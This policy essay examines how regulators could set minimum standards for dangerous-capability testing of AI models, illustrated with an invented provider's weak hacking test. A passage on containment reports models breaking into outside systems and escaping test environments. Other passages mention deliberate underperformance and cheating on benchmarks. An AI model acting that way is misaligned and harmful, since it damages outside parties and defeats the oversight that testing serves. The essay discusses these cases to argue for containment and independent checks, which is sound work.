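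The size of the margin matters most near a threshold. Under METR's protocol, an evaluator who needs to be 95 per cent confident that a model is below a threshold must keep testing until the whole interval lies below it, correcting statistically for stopping early, or else treat the model as above it. Suppose Larkfield has promised stronger safeguards for any model that can solve half of a set of tasks. With 46 final items, Larkfield could rule this out only if the model solved 16 or fewer, about 35 per cent. With 200 items, Larkfield could rule it out if the model solved up to 86, or 43 per cent. A provider with a fairly weak model would therefore gain from writing more test items, which is a better incentive than most evaluation rules create.

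Running the same 46 items again may not help much. If the model always solves 23 of them and never solves the other 23, every run will give 50 per cent, but a different set of 46 might give 40 or 60. According to Executive Gov's summary of AI 800-3, another NIST publication, accuracy on a fixed set of questions and accuracy on similar questions in general may differ and require separate calculations. A regulator cares about accuracy on similar questions in general, because attackers won't limit themselves to what is in the benchmark.

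Tuning on the final test items inflates the score, but in a test of dangerous ability that error is at least on the cautious side. A regulator could let a small provider skip the split between tuning and test items if the provider accepted the inflated score as its official result. Providers near a threshold would seldom choose this, but one whose model scored 5 per cent even after such tuning could save a good deal of work.

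### A specimen clause

The table below turns the guidance into eight requirements. They are only an illustration, and no regulator has proposed them. The last column applies each one to Larkfield's test.

| Minimum practice | What an inspector would check | Larkfield's test |
|---|---|---|
| **Safeguards.** Test the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and report refusals separately from failures. | Model version and number of refusals | Fails: safeguards on, 120 refusals |
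| **Attempts.** Make at least ten attempts at each item. Report the average score and the share of items solved at least once. | Number of runs per item | Fails: one attempt |
| **Tools.** Provide the tools and memory features of the company's own products, and any others that the attacker in the risk scenario would have. | Test settings, compared with the product and the scenario | Depends on Larkfield's products and scenario |
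| **Budget curve.** Report the score at three or more token budgets, the largest at least ten times the smallest. | The curve and the logs behind it | Fails: one run at one setting |
| **Separate data.** Tune the prompt and harness on items that do not appear in the final test. | Lists of items and dates of runs | Fails: no tuning |
| **Failed runs.** Read all failed final runs, or a random sample of 100 if there are more. Fix faults unrelated to ability and run those items again. | A written reason for each failure | Fails: refusals neither fixed nor rerun |
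| **Uncertainty.** Report a 95 per cent interval. Treat the model as above a threshold unless the whole interval is below it. | The calculation | Fails: a score without an interval |
| **Declaration.** Have a named evaluator state in writing that they know of no easy way to raise the score substantially. | The statement, compared with internal messages | Fails: no statement |

An inspector could establish most of these failures in an afternoon, and Larkfield could not reply that experts disagreed about the method.

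To comply, Larkfield would have to repeat the test, with 1,500 attempts for tuning (ten rounds on 150 items) and 460 for the final test (ten attempts at each of 46 items). At AISI's average of about $10 for an attempt with 50 million tokens, the computing would cost about $20,000. Larkfield could get much of the budget curve from the same runs by checking which tasks the model had already solved at 5 million and 15 million tokens. Separate runs with those limits might give somewhat different results, because an agent told it has fewer tokens may plan differently.

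Suppose the model then solves 20 of the 46 items at least once, or 43 per cent. The 95 per cent interval runs from about 29 to 58 per cent and includes the 50 per cent threshold, so Larkfield would have to add the stronger safeguards or write more test items.

Legislators could reasonably choose different figures from those in the clause. Ten attempts, for example, is at the lower end of what leading providers reported for hacking exercises in 2025. The clause also requires the average score, because an attacker cannot always tell which attempt has worked.

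Some models are already tested without safeguards, so providers can hardly object that nobody does this. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that NIST's AI centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, and that developers frequently gave it models with reduced or removed safeguards. Developers can presumably give their own evaluators the same access.

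The clause does not measure how well Larkfield did the tuning. A company could set aside 150 items, spend one afternoon on them and record a few trivial changes to the prompt. In its sample framework for the Code, METR suggests a partial check in which the provider tells evaluators whether it spent at least one full-time working week eliciting the model's abilities in complex agent tasks. That is easy to verify from time sheets, though a week of unskilled work would satisfy it. The clause also lets the provider choose the test, which might have little to do with the risk.

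### When the floor becomes the ceiling

The clause would improve Larkfield's test, but a minimum can also lower the effort of providers who would otherwise have done more. Once a rule requires ten attempts, an evaluator who wants 50 must explain to a manager why the law's figure isn't enough. If a model has a 2 per cent chance of completing an attack on each independent attempt, ten attempts have an 18 per cent chance of revealing the ability, and 50 have a 64 per cent chance. The EU has no experience with such a minimum for AI models, so any estimate of how much it would reduce testing is a guess.

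In a dispute about a fine, a provider that had met every published minimum would have a good excuse for stopping there, even if Article 55 still required more and the clause stated that meeting the minimum does not prove compliance with the Act. The court in Bonn was lenient with 1&1 partly because no binding requirements existed, and a company that had followed binding requirements exactly could expect at least as much leniency. The Commission might therefore find cases like Larkfield's much easier to win and cases about mediocre tests harder.

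Some of the requirements would work better as stopping rules. A clause could require the provider to keep doubling the token budget until a doubling adds less than two percentage points to the model's score, rather than setting a fixed budget. A weak model that gets stuck early would soon meet this condition, while a capable one would need a longer test. Even a provider that wanted to do only the minimum would then have to do more for a more dangerous model.

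Such a rule needs an upper limit on spending. All ten models in AISI's hacking study were still improving at 50 million tokens. Doubling the token budget five more times would raise the average cost of an attempt from $10 to $320, and the cost of Larkfield's 460 final attempts to about $147,000. That is affordable for a company that spent tens of millions of dollars on training, but each further doubling would double the cost again. METR uses twice the cost of human labour as a minimum budget, but a legislator could make it the upper limit, since an attacker who had to pay more than that could hire people instead. The limit might have to be higher for attacks that experts would refuse to carry out.

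### Ageing, cost and box-ticking

Lists of techniques go out of date. In 2024, METR's minimum was step-by-step reasoning, a command line and some way to handle long tasks. That was a useful requirement for the models of the time, but ordinary commercial coding agents now have all three, so a provider could meet it without special effort.

Some practices will not become outdated in this way. Evaluators will need to separate tuning items from final items for as long as they use test scores, and refusals will still hide abilities in ten years. The numbers of attempts and tokens become outdated fastest. To keep the clause from becoming outdated, it describes tools by reference to the provider's own products. When those products gain a new kind of memory, the tests must include it, without an official having to amend the text.

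Cost is a more serious objection for small companies. METR designed its protocol for a small team with "a budget of a few million dollars" and about a month of work. If AISI's figures are typical, computing would take up little of that budget, so most of it would presumably go on skilled staff, whom a young company may not have. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) released between January 2025 and April 2026. It found that only one met all four of its proposed practices and that most met none. Those practices differ from the specimen clause, but the result suggests that any binding minimum would require many developers to change what they do.

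EU law also requires burdens to be proportionate to their aim. *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations* (2026) argues that regulators have little guidance on how much evaluation effort they can legally justify, and may therefore demand too little or too much. To write a minimum clause, regulators must decide how much effort they can justify and state it in numbers, which a company could then challenge. Open wording lets them postpone that decision until a dispute arises.

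A legislator could reduce the cost for small providers without lowering the standard for dangerous models. In advice summarised by AISI, France's evaluation institute recommends that evaluators with limited resources first decide what decision the test will inform, then run lightweight tests to see whether deeper testing is needed. A small provider could start by testing the model on 50 items with the safeguards off, and carry out the rest of the clause only if the model solved more than a few. Switching off safeguards and reading failed runs take few resources and should be required of everyone. The clause should also require evaluators to fine-tune any model whose weights are published, because users can fine-tune it and remove its safeguards.

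The last objection is that a checklist replaces judgement. An evaluator who has ticked eight boxes may stop thinking about whether the test resembles the risk. AISI calls elicitation "part science, part craft" and treats the more intuitive parts as norms that its researchers are still developing. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a NIST draft from August that helps organisations design their own assessments instead of using the same test for everyone.

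As an alternative, *Declare and Justify* (2024) proposes that regulation should require developers to state and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations. These include the assumptions that the elicitation was adequate, that the developer has considered all the important threats, and that the test tasks are a good substitute for the real danger. A developer would have to halt development if it could not justify its assumptions or if the tests showed unacceptable danger.

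This would make evaluators think about what their test left out. But officials would have to decide whether each justification was adequate, which is as hard as deciding what counts as state of the art. The paper also concedes that developers cannot currently justify many of these assumptions well, so a strict regulator might have to stop nearly every developer. The idea works better as a supplement to the checklist. Larkfield could complete the checklist and then explain in two pages why its test was a fair measure of the risk. The checklist would catch crude faults, and an expert could question the explanation.

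The signed declaration has a similar purpose. The evaluator declares that they knew of no easy way to improve the test, which is a question of fact, whereas the test's adequacy is a matter of opinion. If an engineer had messaged the evaluator a week earlier to say that a better harness doubled the score, that message would contradict the declaration. And if Larkfield had submitted the declaration in answer to a request for information, the Commission could fine it for giving a misleading answer.

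### Keeping strong tests contained

A thorough hacking test gives a capable model good tools, a long time to work and no safeguards. If the test environment has a fault, the model may attack real systems. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* refers to reports that OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

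Both companies are among the most experienced evaluators in the industry, and a legal minimum would require companies with far less experience to run the same kind of test. Legislators should therefore not adopt the specimen clause without a ninth requirement, on containment. The provider would have to run such tests in an environment with no route to outside systems, have someone who did not build the environment check its isolation before the first run, and monitor the agent closely enough to stop it. The provider would also have to protect the unprotected model from theft, because a thief would have no safeguards to defeat. METR's sample framework likewise pairs evaluators' access to unprotected models with corresponding security measures.

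Containment can also lower the score. The International Network advises evaluators to disable internet access where it isn't essential, partly because models may search for the answers online. But a real attacker would have internet access, and a model that normally looks up documentation will do worse without it. METR's list of spurious failures includes isolation that is stricter than the evaluators intended. Evaluators can recover some of the loss by putting copies of manuals and software libraries inside the environment and building realistic targets in it. They should record what the model lacked and allow for it in the safety margin.

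A provider that cannot build a secure environment should hire an evaluator that has one. Governments could also help. NIST's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI support testing in classified environments, according to Edwards. But those agreements serve American national security, and a small European company would need something comparable at home. Until the company had access to such an environment, a regulator might reasonably accept a weaker test with a large safety margin, since a test that isn't contained could cause the harm the law is meant to prevent.

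### Fixed steps and relative floors

The clause sets fixed numbers for attempts and token budgets, which somebody must keep up to date. A relative floor avoids this by tying the requirement to something that changes as the field advances, such as the best public result on the same test. The second draft of the Code did something similar when it compared a provider's elicitation with the best-known combination of techniques.

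The comparison cannot be applied literally to a new model, because nobody outside the company has tested it. A regulator could instead use a step from METR's guidelines, in which evaluators check their procedure on a reference model whose performance is known. Suppose the best public score for an open-weight model on a hacking benchmark is 61 per cent, and Larkfield gets 35 per cent when it runs its own method on that model. The 26-point gap shows that the method is weak, whatever Larkfield's own model can do. The rule could require a company's result on the reference model to be within five points of the best score published at least three months before the test. If someone later published a method that reached 75 per cent, the required score would rise without any change to the rule's text.

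| | Fixed steps | Matching the best public result |
|---|---|---|
| What the provider must do | Follow the listed practices | Reproduce a published score with its own method |
| Knows the requirement in advance | Yes | Yes, if the rule has a cut-off date |
| Effect of better methods | None until an official amends the list | Floor rises after publication |
| Works for private or new tests | Yes | No |
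| Main way to evade it | Do each step badly | Choose a test with weak public results |

The relative floor also has problems. A public record score may be too high because the model cheated or had seen the answers, so somebody would have to verify it before it became binding. A provider could avoid the comparison by choosing an obscure benchmark that nobody else had tested carefully. Companies would also have less reason to publish better methods, because doing so would raise the floor for themselves as well as for their competitors. The floor would then depend heavily on results from public institutes such as AISI, which have no models to sell.

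Success on the reference model does not guarantee a fair test of the new one either. A harness that suits one model can hold another back, as GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 showed. Larkfield might also put less effort into testing the new model than it put into the reference model. An inspector could catch obvious differences by comparing the two sets of logs.

A regulator could use each approach where it is stronger, since the two fail in different ways. Fixed wording suits practices that change little over time, such as switching off safeguards, separating the data, reading failed runs and reporting uncertainty. For tools, attempts and token budgets, a comparison with the provider's own products and with the best verified public result would stay relevant longer than any fixed number.

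A regulator could set an even more demanding floor using METR's basic criterion for adequate elicitation: "could another team rapidly and predictably improve model performance on the test set tasks?" For example, it could give outside specialists two weeks with the model and require the provider to repeat its evaluation if they raised the final score by more than ten points. This floor needs no list of techniques and cannot become outdated, because the specialists would use whatever works at the time. But a provider could not be sure beforehand that it had done enough, so requiring a new test after a failed check would be fairer than imposing a fine. The specialists would need access to the model without its safeguards and records of what the provider had already tried.

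## Requiring records, model access and outside checks

A regulator could also let the provider choose its method but require evidence outsiders can check. Larkfield, the invented provider that ran one weak hacking test, could still choose any test, but it would have to keep a full record of what it did and let an independent evaluator examine the model.

### What a complete record contains

Companies would first have to record their method and their reasons for choosing it. Larkfield would have to write down that it ran 200 items once, with the safeguards on, and explain why. The Code of Practice already commits signatories to record why they chose a method, but a rule in the AI Act would also cover companies that have not signed.

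The provider would also keep its logs, including the model version, the prompts, the settings, every raw answer, and any runs it started and then discarded. These logs would take little storage. If Larkfield made 460 attempts and each used 50 million tokens, the logs would hold 23 billion tokens, or 92 gigabytes at about four bytes per token, which fits on a laptop. Keeping the tested version of the model takes more space, but a trillion weights at two bytes each need only two terabytes.

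With those files, an outsider can repeat the test. The rule would have to specify how close the second result must be, because a model's score varies from run to run. For a score of 22 per cent on 200 items, two sound runs could differ by about 8 percentage points by chance if the results varied independently. The difference would usually be smaller because both runs use the same items. A second score of 26 per cent would be no cause for concern, but 40 per cent would suggest that the record was incomplete.

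The last entries are the uncertainty and the safety margin. Suppose Larkfield promises stronger safeguards for any model that solves half the items, but has not fine-tuned the model it tests. It might set its limit at 40 per cent to allow for the higher score that fine-tuning might produce. The margin means much more if Larkfield sets it before seeing the score, so the rule could require the company to send the AI Office a dated plan with the limit, the number of runs and the conditions for stopping. Larkfield would then be departing from its plan if it repeated a test until it got a low score.

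If records were required, officials would learn about the refusals on the first day of the case instead of having to search for them. They could also treat a missing log as a breach in itself, without arguing about the state of the art. But the requirement wouldn't improve the test. Larkfield could document its single run perfectly, and the run would still be useless as a measure of hacking ability.

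### Three reporting templates

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, April 2025) proposes a template for what evaluators should report, focusing on the circumstances of a test. It has six headings: who the evaluators are, what they tested, how they tested it, what access and resources they had, how the company chose and paid them, and who reviewed their work. Under each heading, evaluators should justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations.

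*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) goes into more technical detail on benchmarks of chemical and biological ability. The team consulted 23 experts and drew up 28 criteria. At most 23 apply to any one test, because some are alternatives, such as the separate sets for human and automatic graders. The criteria cover the threat, how the test was built, elicitation, the model's performance, a baseline such as human experts' scores, and how the results are interpreted. For instance, a report should state which safeguards were active and what result would have changed the company's conclusion.

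*Evaluation Cards*, the June 2026 monitoring tool, automatically collects data on published results. Its framework covers a test from design to publication, and the software checks 28 fields for which public information is likely to exist. It shows readers whether they could repeat a test, how complete the documentation is, who reported the score, and whether that score can be compared with others.

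| Template | Tests covered | Findings on existing reports |
|---|---|---|
| Audit Cards | Any evaluation of a leading model | 20 reports scored 0.86 out of 2 on average |
| STREAM | Chemical and biological benchmarks | Three detailed reports left 7 of 23 criteria entirely unmet |
| Evaluation Cards | Any published benchmark result | 96.5% of results lacked at least one basic setting |

Staufer and colleagues found that reports from 2023 to 2025 described the scope of a test fairly well, with an average score of 1.25. The reports averaged only 0.35 on evaluators' access and resources, and 0.15 on how companies chose and paid evaluators. Scores for four Google DeepMind documents ranged from 0.56 to 1.44, so reporting varied even within one company.

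*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one of the reports partly met 16 of the criteria. None gave an example question, full details of elicitation, or a result that would have disproved the company's conclusion. All three reports came out before STREAM. The study chose them because they were among the most detailed of their time, so other companies would probably have done worse.

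One of their examples shows how much a missing detail can matter. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59 per cent on a virology test, which suggests no progress. But OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. When the test's makers later used a harder version, in which the model must find all the correct answers, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35. The makers had not yet published their recommendation to use the harder version when OpenAI wrote its report, but a note on how the easier format might limit the scores would have warned readers not to conclude that the two models were equal.

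*Evaluation Cards* reports even simpler omissions. The token cap was missing from 95.6 per cent of results, and results for agent tests never included the evaluation plan or limits. Where a developer and an outsider had both published results for the same model and benchmark, the developer's entries contained almost none of the basic settings, while the outsider's contained about a sixth of them. No benchmark in the collection had a link to a plan registered in advance. These figures cover only public data, so companies may well have the settings in their own files.

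The choice of template would decide whether a regulator caught Larkfield. If Larkfield published its temperature (a setting that controls how varied a model's answers are) and its token cap, *Evaluation Cards* would raise no reproducibility warning for an ordinary benchmark. STREAM would expose the fault because it has a criterion for active safeguards. A legal duty should therefore include STREAM's fields on elicitation and Audit Cards' fields on access and payment.

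All three templates measure the quality of the reporting, not of the test itself. Under the Audit Cards scoring, a report can earn full marks for review by stating that nobody reviewed the work and explaining why. If a regulator published STREAM scores as a league table, companies might write better reports about the same weak tests. But the templates' fields should remain useful, because evaluators will still need to state which version they tested long after today's benchmarks have become too easy.

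### Three levels of access for outside evaluators

Outside evaluators can check a record only if they can also use the model. The Code requires signatories to give them "adequate" access. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists the Code's examples of such access, but the Code does not specify how much access each kind of test needs. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, January 2026) proposes three levels of access and matches each to a term in the Code's glossary.

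Black-box access lets evaluators send the model questions and read its answers and, in some cases, its written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings and the ability to fine-tune it. White-box access lets evaluators inspect and change the model's internal states and design their own training objectives.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 adds | Level 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
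| Term in the Code | "Best practice" | "State of the art" | "More innovative" |
| Model access | Black-box, including versions without refusals, with filters on or off | Grey-box, including fine-tuning and the probability of each output token | White-box, including full access to internal states and filters |
| Information | System prompt, tools, and general statements about internal tests | Detailed methods of internal tests | Full internal reports and transcripts |
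| Time | At least 20 business days | No more than Level 1 | More than 20 business days |

Deeper levels of access can save time as well as reveal more. If a model picks the right answer to a multiple-choice question 30 per cent of the time, an evaluator with black-box access needs about 320 answers to estimate that rate to within 5 percentage points. An evaluator who can see the token probabilities may need only one query. This doesn't work for a long hacking task, where success depends on thousands of tokens in sequence. Fine-tuning and white-box methods are more useful there.

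Evaluators would find Larkfield's fault at Level 1, since they could switch the safeguards off. The main reasons to go beyond Level 1 are hidden abilities and deliberate underperformance.

Deeper access carries risks. Evaluators can use token probabilities to work out some of a model's design, and someone could misuse a version without safeguards or leak a way to defeat the safeguards. Charnock and colleagues argue that companies can control most of these risks by keeping the weights on their own servers, limiting each evaluator's account and using confidentiality agreements. They consider Level 2 "clearly within reach" for leading companies.

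### Who set the levels, and would they last?

The proposal shows how a regulator could replace a vague phrase like "appropriate access" with something an inspector can check, such as whether evaluators were able to fine-tune a model. But five researchers matched the levels to legal terms using their own judgement, based on public information, existing literature and discussions with experts. Neither the AI Office nor the providers have adopted the proposal, and Charnock and colleagues expect it to need corrections.

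Some of the level assignments can already be disputed. Level 1 represents best practice, which the Code defines by what providers accept. But the 20 days of access in Level 1, which come from an example in the Code, are more than a leading provider had been giving. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had only a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The evidence for Level 2 is access that companies had given at some point, such as the fine-tuning OpenAI offered in 2023. Charnock and colleagues place white-box access above the state of the art because no outside evaluator has tried it on a closed model. But the Code's definition of the state of the art includes the forefront of research, and researchers have used white-box methods successfully on open models, so a regulator could argue that Level 3 is already the state of the art. The Code also lists internal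 activations, gradients and written reasoning as examples of adequate access, without ranking them.

The labels will probably be out of date within two years. If every provider lets evaluators fine-tune its models by 2028, Level 2 will have become best practice. If one company then allows a white-box test, Level 3 will be hard to describe as beyond the state of the art. Best practice could also get weaker if providers agreed to stop sharing their models' written reasoning. The descriptions of the levels would still be usable, so a regulator should require "Level 2 access" by name and decide separately when to raise the requirement.

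Charnock and colleagues suggest Level 1 for minor updates and low-risk models, and Level 2 for significant jumps in capability. If the provider decides whether a jump has occurred, a weak internal test will also lead to a weak external one. Larkfield, for example, would cite its 22 per cent and offer Level 1. A regulator could avoid this by basing the level on training computation, or on a screening test run by someone other than the provider.

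### California and New York: publish a framework and follow it

American states have relied more on disclosure than on standards for the tests themselves. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers to write, implement and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A clause quoted in METR's sample framework requires the developer to describe its approach to incorporating national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices".

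The clause only requires a developer to describe its approach, which could be to consider published standards each year and adopt those it finds suitable. The best practices the clause refers to are also those the industry agrees on, which leaves out a better method from a university group. The enforceable part is that the developer must implement what it has published. If a company's framework promised ten attempts per task and the logs showed one, the attorney general could prove a breach without calling an AI expert.

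A cautious company will therefore promise less. Suppose Larkfield promises in its framework to run one public benchmark before each release, while a rival promises fine-tuning and ten attempts. If the rival skips the fine-tuning once, it has broken its framework, even though its test was far better than Larkfield's. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so Larkfield could get into trouble for calling its test state of the art, but it could avoid that by describing the test plainly.

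New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027, leaves much the same gap. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* says both laws require large developers to explain their practices, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that neither requires an independent audit. Advocates had pushed for audits in both states, but the provisions did not make it into the final laws, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Only New York's attorney general can enforce the RAISE Act's safety duties, so an outside researcher who spots a bad test cannot sue over it.

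### Illinois: an auditor for the framework

Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, adds the missing check by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The requirement applies from 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from documenting risk management to demonstrating that it works.

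How much Illinois's audit requirement improves evaluations depends on what the auditor examines, and law firms describe this differently. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* refers to audits "examining model risks and mitigations", which sounds as if the auditor would judge the tests. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an audit of the company's compliance with the Act and of its internal controls. But DLA Piper (2026) quotes the statute, which requires "an independent audit of compliance" with the section on frameworks. On that wording, the auditor compares what the company did with what it promised.

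An auditor could complete such a review without running the model. If Larkfield had promised one benchmark run, the auditor would find one run in the log and report that the company had complied. Latham & Watkins add that the standard is whether the developer has "substantially complied", which leaves room for small departures.

The Act does require audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". This is another open phrase, and it covers the auditor's work, not the developer's testing. Accountants have long-established standards for checking company accounts, but nobody has had time to develop an equivalent for the safety of AI models.

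The audit should still improve on self-reporting. The auditor must have technical expertise in frontier model safety, and Wilson Sonsini notes that the developer must hand over all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. The developer must publish a high-level summary within 30 days. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the developer's transparency reports must also summarise its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. An auditor who noticed that 120 refusals had produced Larkfield's low score could put that in the recommendations, even if the company had broken no promise.

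The fines are small for companies of this size. Carahsoft's *IL AI Safety Measures Act*, a guide from a technology vendor, lists maximum fines of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The AI Act's maximum rises with a company's turnover.

### California's voluntary auditors

In September 2026 California approved two more laws that regulate AI auditors but impose no new duties on developers. According to CIO Dive, AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. Under SB 813, a state agency will designate "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The agency must publish its criteria by 1 January 2028.

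Under SB 813, each organisation applying to become an approved tester proposes its own benchmarks, metrics and methodologies, and the agency decides whether the organisation is competent. The state can suspend an organisation that fails to follow appropriate standards, keeps poor records or misrepresents its work. Letting testers propose their own methods avoids writing a benchmark into law, but a developer may look for whichever approved organisation has the easiest test.

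An earlier version of the bill would have had a state commission write a minimum compliance standard and a more demanding one that reflected "emerging best practices", according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final text includes neither standard.

The final law also states that no developer has to hire an auditor. The main incentive it offers for hiring one is that, if someone claims in court that a model caused harm, an audit performed to a standard identified under the law is relevant evidence, though it does not settle the case. A company that already tests well may want that evidence, but Larkfield would probably do without it.

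| Law | What the developer must do about evaluation | Outside check | If Larkfield promises only one benchmark run |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish a framework and follow it | None required | Probably complies, if the framework covers the required topics |
| New York RAISE Act | Describe its practices | None required | Probably complies |
| Illinois SB 315 | Publish a framework and follow it, and summarise its risk assessments | Annual audit from 2028 | Auditor confirms that it ran the benchmark |
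| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nothing new | Voluntary | The laws do not apply unless it wants an audit |

Unlike the Illinois auditor, the Code's external evaluator has to assess the model's systemic risks, so a weak promise by the provider does not limit what the evaluator may find. A law that combined the two roles would have an evaluator test the model and an auditor check that the company acted on the result.

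### Who pays, who is qualified and what stays secret

The company being audited usually pays the auditor. Illinois and California both forbid fees that depend on the result, and McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that an Illinois auditor may have no other financial interest in the developer. These rules prevent crude bribery, but auditors still have a reason to please the developer because they want to be hired again the next year.

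Soder and Oueslati (2025), in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, argued for compulsory outside assessment while the EU was still drafting the Code. They point out that EU law already requires it for boilers, syringes and very large online platforms, and cite Enron and Wirecard as proof that companies cannot be trusted to check themselves. But both companies had outside auditors, who approved their accounts for years before the frauds came out, so these examples support outside assessment only if someone also supervises the assessors. Soder and Oueslati propose an accreditation scheme run by the AI Office. The Office could go further and assign evaluators itself, with providers paying into a common fund, so that no evaluator would depend on a lenient report to get its next contract.

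There may not be enough evaluators to assign, even though a rough estimate suggests that the number needed is modest. If 30 new models a year each needed four people for 20 business days on each of the Code's four main risks, the work would take 9,600 person-days, or about 44 people working full time. But few people can test a model for both biological and hacking risks, companies often release models within weeks of one another, and the best candidates can earn more at the companies they would be checking. Illinois has left about a year and a half between passing its law and the first audits, which gives auditing firms some time to hire and train.

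Trade secrets are a more manageable problem, because the public, the evaluator and the regulator don't all need the same information. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that companies leave dangerous details out of public reports, show them to an independent body such as a government institute, and publish that body's statement. SB 813 lets auditors redact trade secrets from their annual reports to the state, but requires them to explain each redaction and keep the full version for five years. A rule could also list facts that providers may never withhold from the regulator, such as how many attempts they allowed or whether the safeguards were on, since companies have much less reason to hide these than the good reason they have to hide a model's design or a recipe for a toxin.

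### When no evaluator can be found

The Code's exception for providers that cannot find a qualified evaluator makes sense while evaluators are scarce, because a shortage should not delay a release indefinitely. Soder and Oueslati, who wanted outside assessment to be the default, also accepted such an exception, but only after the provider had searched for four weeks.

A provider's search for an evaluator can fail because of the terms it offers. If Larkfield invites three firms to spend one week on its model in August, for a low fee and with the safeguards on, all three may refuse, and Larkfield can then report that it found nobody. To check that claim, an official would need the invitations, the terms and the replies. The AI Office could make such cases easier to judge by publishing standard terms, such as 20 business days, Level 1 access and a market fee. A provider could rely on the exception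 only if it had offered those terms to every accredited evaluator in the field, early enough for them to accept.

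## Who writes the standard and how it stays current

Standard terms for outside evaluators would go out of date, just as a list of benchmarks or a minimum number of attempts would. If Larkfield, the invented provider, tests a model in 2028 with a method that officials approved in 2026, it may learn very little even if it complies fully. Any concrete rule therefore needs a procedure for changing it. The EU has several such procedures, which differ in speed, legal force and who decides.

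*The Bathtub of European AI Governance* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi et al., 2026) distinguishes three levels at which the AI Act's requirements are developed. Legislators write general duties, the Commission and standards bodies work out what those duties mean for particular technologies, and companies turn those interpretations into software and tests. Practice can adapt at every level. An evaluator can fix a test harness in a day, but the fix doesn't change anyone's legal duties until someone at a higher level adopts it.

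### How long each kind of update takes

| Route | Who decides | Recent duration | Can it tell providers how to evaluate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amending the AI Act | Parliament and Council, on a Commission proposal | 8 months in 2025–26, over 3 years for the original Act | Yes |
| Delegated act | Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | Drafting time, then usually 3 to 6 months | No, but it can change what they must document |
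| Implementing act with common rules | Commission, with a committee of member states | Not yet used | Yes, but only if the Code is missing or inadequate |
| Revising the Code | Independent experts draft, Commission assesses | 11 months for the first version, then 3 weeks | Yes, for signatories |
| Guidance | Commission and AI Office | About 3 months for guidelines in 2025 | It can only interpret existing duties |
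| Harmonised standard | European standards bodies, at the Commission's request | Over 3 years for high-risk systems | Yes, with a presumption of compliance |
| Technical guidance | NIST or the international evaluation network | Over 6 months in draft at NIST, about 20 months at the network | It can only advise |

To amend the Act, the Commission proposes a change, Parliament and the Council negotiate a common text, and both vote on it. The Commission proposed the 2026 amendment on 19 November 2025 (SCL, *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Parliament and the Council failed to agree in April but reached agreement in May. Parliament voted on 16 June (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026), the Council followed on 29 June, and the new rules took effect on 27 July.

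Eight months is fast for EU legislation, and the negotiators had a strong reason to hurry because the duties for high-risk systems would otherwise have begun on 2 August. But leading models went from 23 to 80 per cent on SWE-bench Pro in the same length of time, so a benchmark named in the Act could be useless before legislators replaced it.

### What the Commission can change by itself

A delegated act is quicker. The Commission drafts it, consults national experts and adopts it. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, which either can extend by another three. The wait ends early if both say they won't object.

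*Article 51, EU AI Act* (2024) requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts, when necessary, to amend the computing threshold and "supplement benchmarks and indicators". These benchmarks help decide which models belong to the regulated class, but they don't determine how providers must test models in that class. The European Parliament and Council's amended Act lists every article under which the Commission may adopt delegated acts, and the list doesn't include Article 55, which contains the duty to evaluate. The Commission therefore cannot use delegated acts to add a list of required tests to that duty.

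The Commission can, however, amend Annex XI, which specifies the technical documentation that providers must keep. For models with systemic risk, this documentation must already describe evaluation strategies and results. Article 53(6) lets the Commission update the annex in light of technological developments, so it could add the number of attempts, the token budget and the safeguard settings. If Larkfield objected that counting attempts has nothing to do with new technology, the Commission could answer that agents have made these settings far more important than when legislators wrote the annex. Amending the annex is probably the fastest way to make detailed test records compulsory for providers that have not signed the Code.

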